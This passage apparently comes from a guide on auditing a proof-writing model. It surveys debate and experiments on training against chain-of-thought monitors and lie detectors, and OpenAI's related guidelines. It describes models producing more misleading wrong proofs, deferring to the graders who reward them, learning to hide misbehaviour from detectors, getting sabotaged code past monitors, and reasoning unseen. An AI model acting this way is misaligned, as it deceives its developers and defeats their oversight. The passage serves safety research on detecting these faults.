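Outsiders can take this role too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will use training data and versions of the models saved during training to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

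#### The trend in f

The developer should repeat the audit at several points during training, each time on new proofs, to see whether f is rising. Suppose the approval rate rises from 64% to 73%, while the specialists still find that 30% of the proofs are correct and t is still 0.85. Then f must have risen from 0.55 to 0.68. With 140 wrong proofs in each audit, that rise is just over two standard errors, so the developer could detect it but might miss a smaller one.

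The students may also change as they gain practice or get tired. To separate this from changes in the model, the developer can add some of the model's original proofs to every batch. If the students approve more of the new version's wrong proofs but no more of the original wrong ones, the model's proofs have become more misleading. If they approve more of both, the students have probably become less careful.

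#### Abstention on solvable tasks

To check that the correction hasn't made the model abstain too often, the developer should test the new version on theorems that the old version reliably proved, for example in seven out of eight attempts. If the new version abstains on 60% of the unsolvable tasks and 5% of these theorems, its abstentions help identify unsolvable tasks. If the rates are 60% and 55%, it has mostly just become less likely to answer.

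General tests of ability may not reveal this kind of loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and that their methods might harm abilities they didn't measure. The solvable tasks should come from the same field as the failure.

#### Answers that follow the evaluator's opinion

After a correction, the developer should repeat the earlier test of whether an expert's note can sway the model, this time using the opinions of the people who supplied the labels, and run it on both the old and new versions. If the old version's verdict depends on the grader's opinion for 12% of the theorems and the new version's for 30%, training has made the model more responsive to its graders, even if its average accuracy rose.

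The note should state the opinion without any reasons, since a model should change its verdict when shown a counterexample. The developer can also attribute the same opinion to an equally qualified person who doesn't grade the model. If the model defers to both people, it may put too much trust in experts, but if it defers only to its graders, it has probably learned something about where its reward comes from.

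### Training on a signal or keeping it for testing

These tests would also make good training signals, as would lie detectors and monitors that read the model's chain of thought. The developer could reward the model for passing them. But training against a detector can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Researchers disagree about how many signals developers should keep out of training to avoid this.

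*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises Matt MacDermott's argument for keeping some tests out of training. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend). A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but models trained against it can easily learn to pass without being aligned. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, every model passes, and each still has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer only uses the test to discard models that fail, then out of 100 ideas, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

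A second, equally good test with independent results would raise this to 90%. But the calculation assumes that the developer draws each new idea from the same list. A developer who studies the failures and adjusts the next idea until it passes is starting to train against the test.

Bronson Schoen, whom the post quotes, argues that developers who train only on a model's behaviour can still look for problems in its chain of thought and then in its internal computations, but if they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper signal left to check. He also expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless somebody has already shown that it hides problems, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

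On the other side, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no basic reason why developers may train on a model's outputs but not its internals, and thinks experiments should settle the question. Some things may be easier to specify from the internals, such as whether the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. He worries less about training against a fixed detector than against one that developers keep retraining, because developers who use a fixed one can probably still build another for testing afterwards.

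The post cites some encouraging experiments. Researchers at FAR.AI included a lie detector in training. Models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, but more than 85% of the time when it caught fewer than about 70%. Other safeguards, such as a strong penalty for departing from an honest original model, also led to honesty. An Anthropic experiment deliberately rewarded a model for getting sabotaged code past its monitors. Reasoning didn't help the model do this once training included separate monitors for its code and its reasoning.

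The students catch only 45% of wrong proofs, or 54% with the critic, both well below FAR.AI's 80% threshold. That threshold comes from a different task and may not apply to proofs, but the comparison gives the developer no reason to think the students are good enough to train against safely.

The behaviour a signal rewards may matter as much as the signal's accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues, also quoted in the post, found that the chain of thought became less useful for monitoring when rewards on it conflicted with the reward for the final output. Rewarding clear reasoning probably conflicts with little else, but penalising the model for mentioning a shortcut conflicts directly with still rewarding it for taking that shortcut.

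The post's author tentatively favours training on a diverse set of signals, perhaps a large one, and keeping others for testing. This seems right for sloppy work like the flawed proof, but the developer should be slow to train on a signal kept for testing, because that is hard to undo. The developer might train on the students' verdicts and half of the specialists' grades, and keep the other half and the second panel for testing.

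OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule. On 28 September 2026, it published initial guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz also lists preventing training on the chain of thought among the guidelines. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

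A signal can enter training by accident even when a developer's policy is to keep it out. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examines the effects. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reviewed the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The developer in the flawed-proof example could make a similar mistake by letting the students see the specialists' comments. The students' verdicts would then reflect the reserved signal, and the model would be trained on it.

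A signal can also weaken when nobody trains on it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two rough indicators at OpenAI: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Better text prediction and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over their written reasoning. They conclude that the chain of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

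OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how well it can monitor its models. The developer can do the same on a small scale with the test of graders' opinions. If the model's verdicts still follow the grader's note but its reasoning no longer mentions the note, the developer can no longer use the chain of thought to test for that fault.
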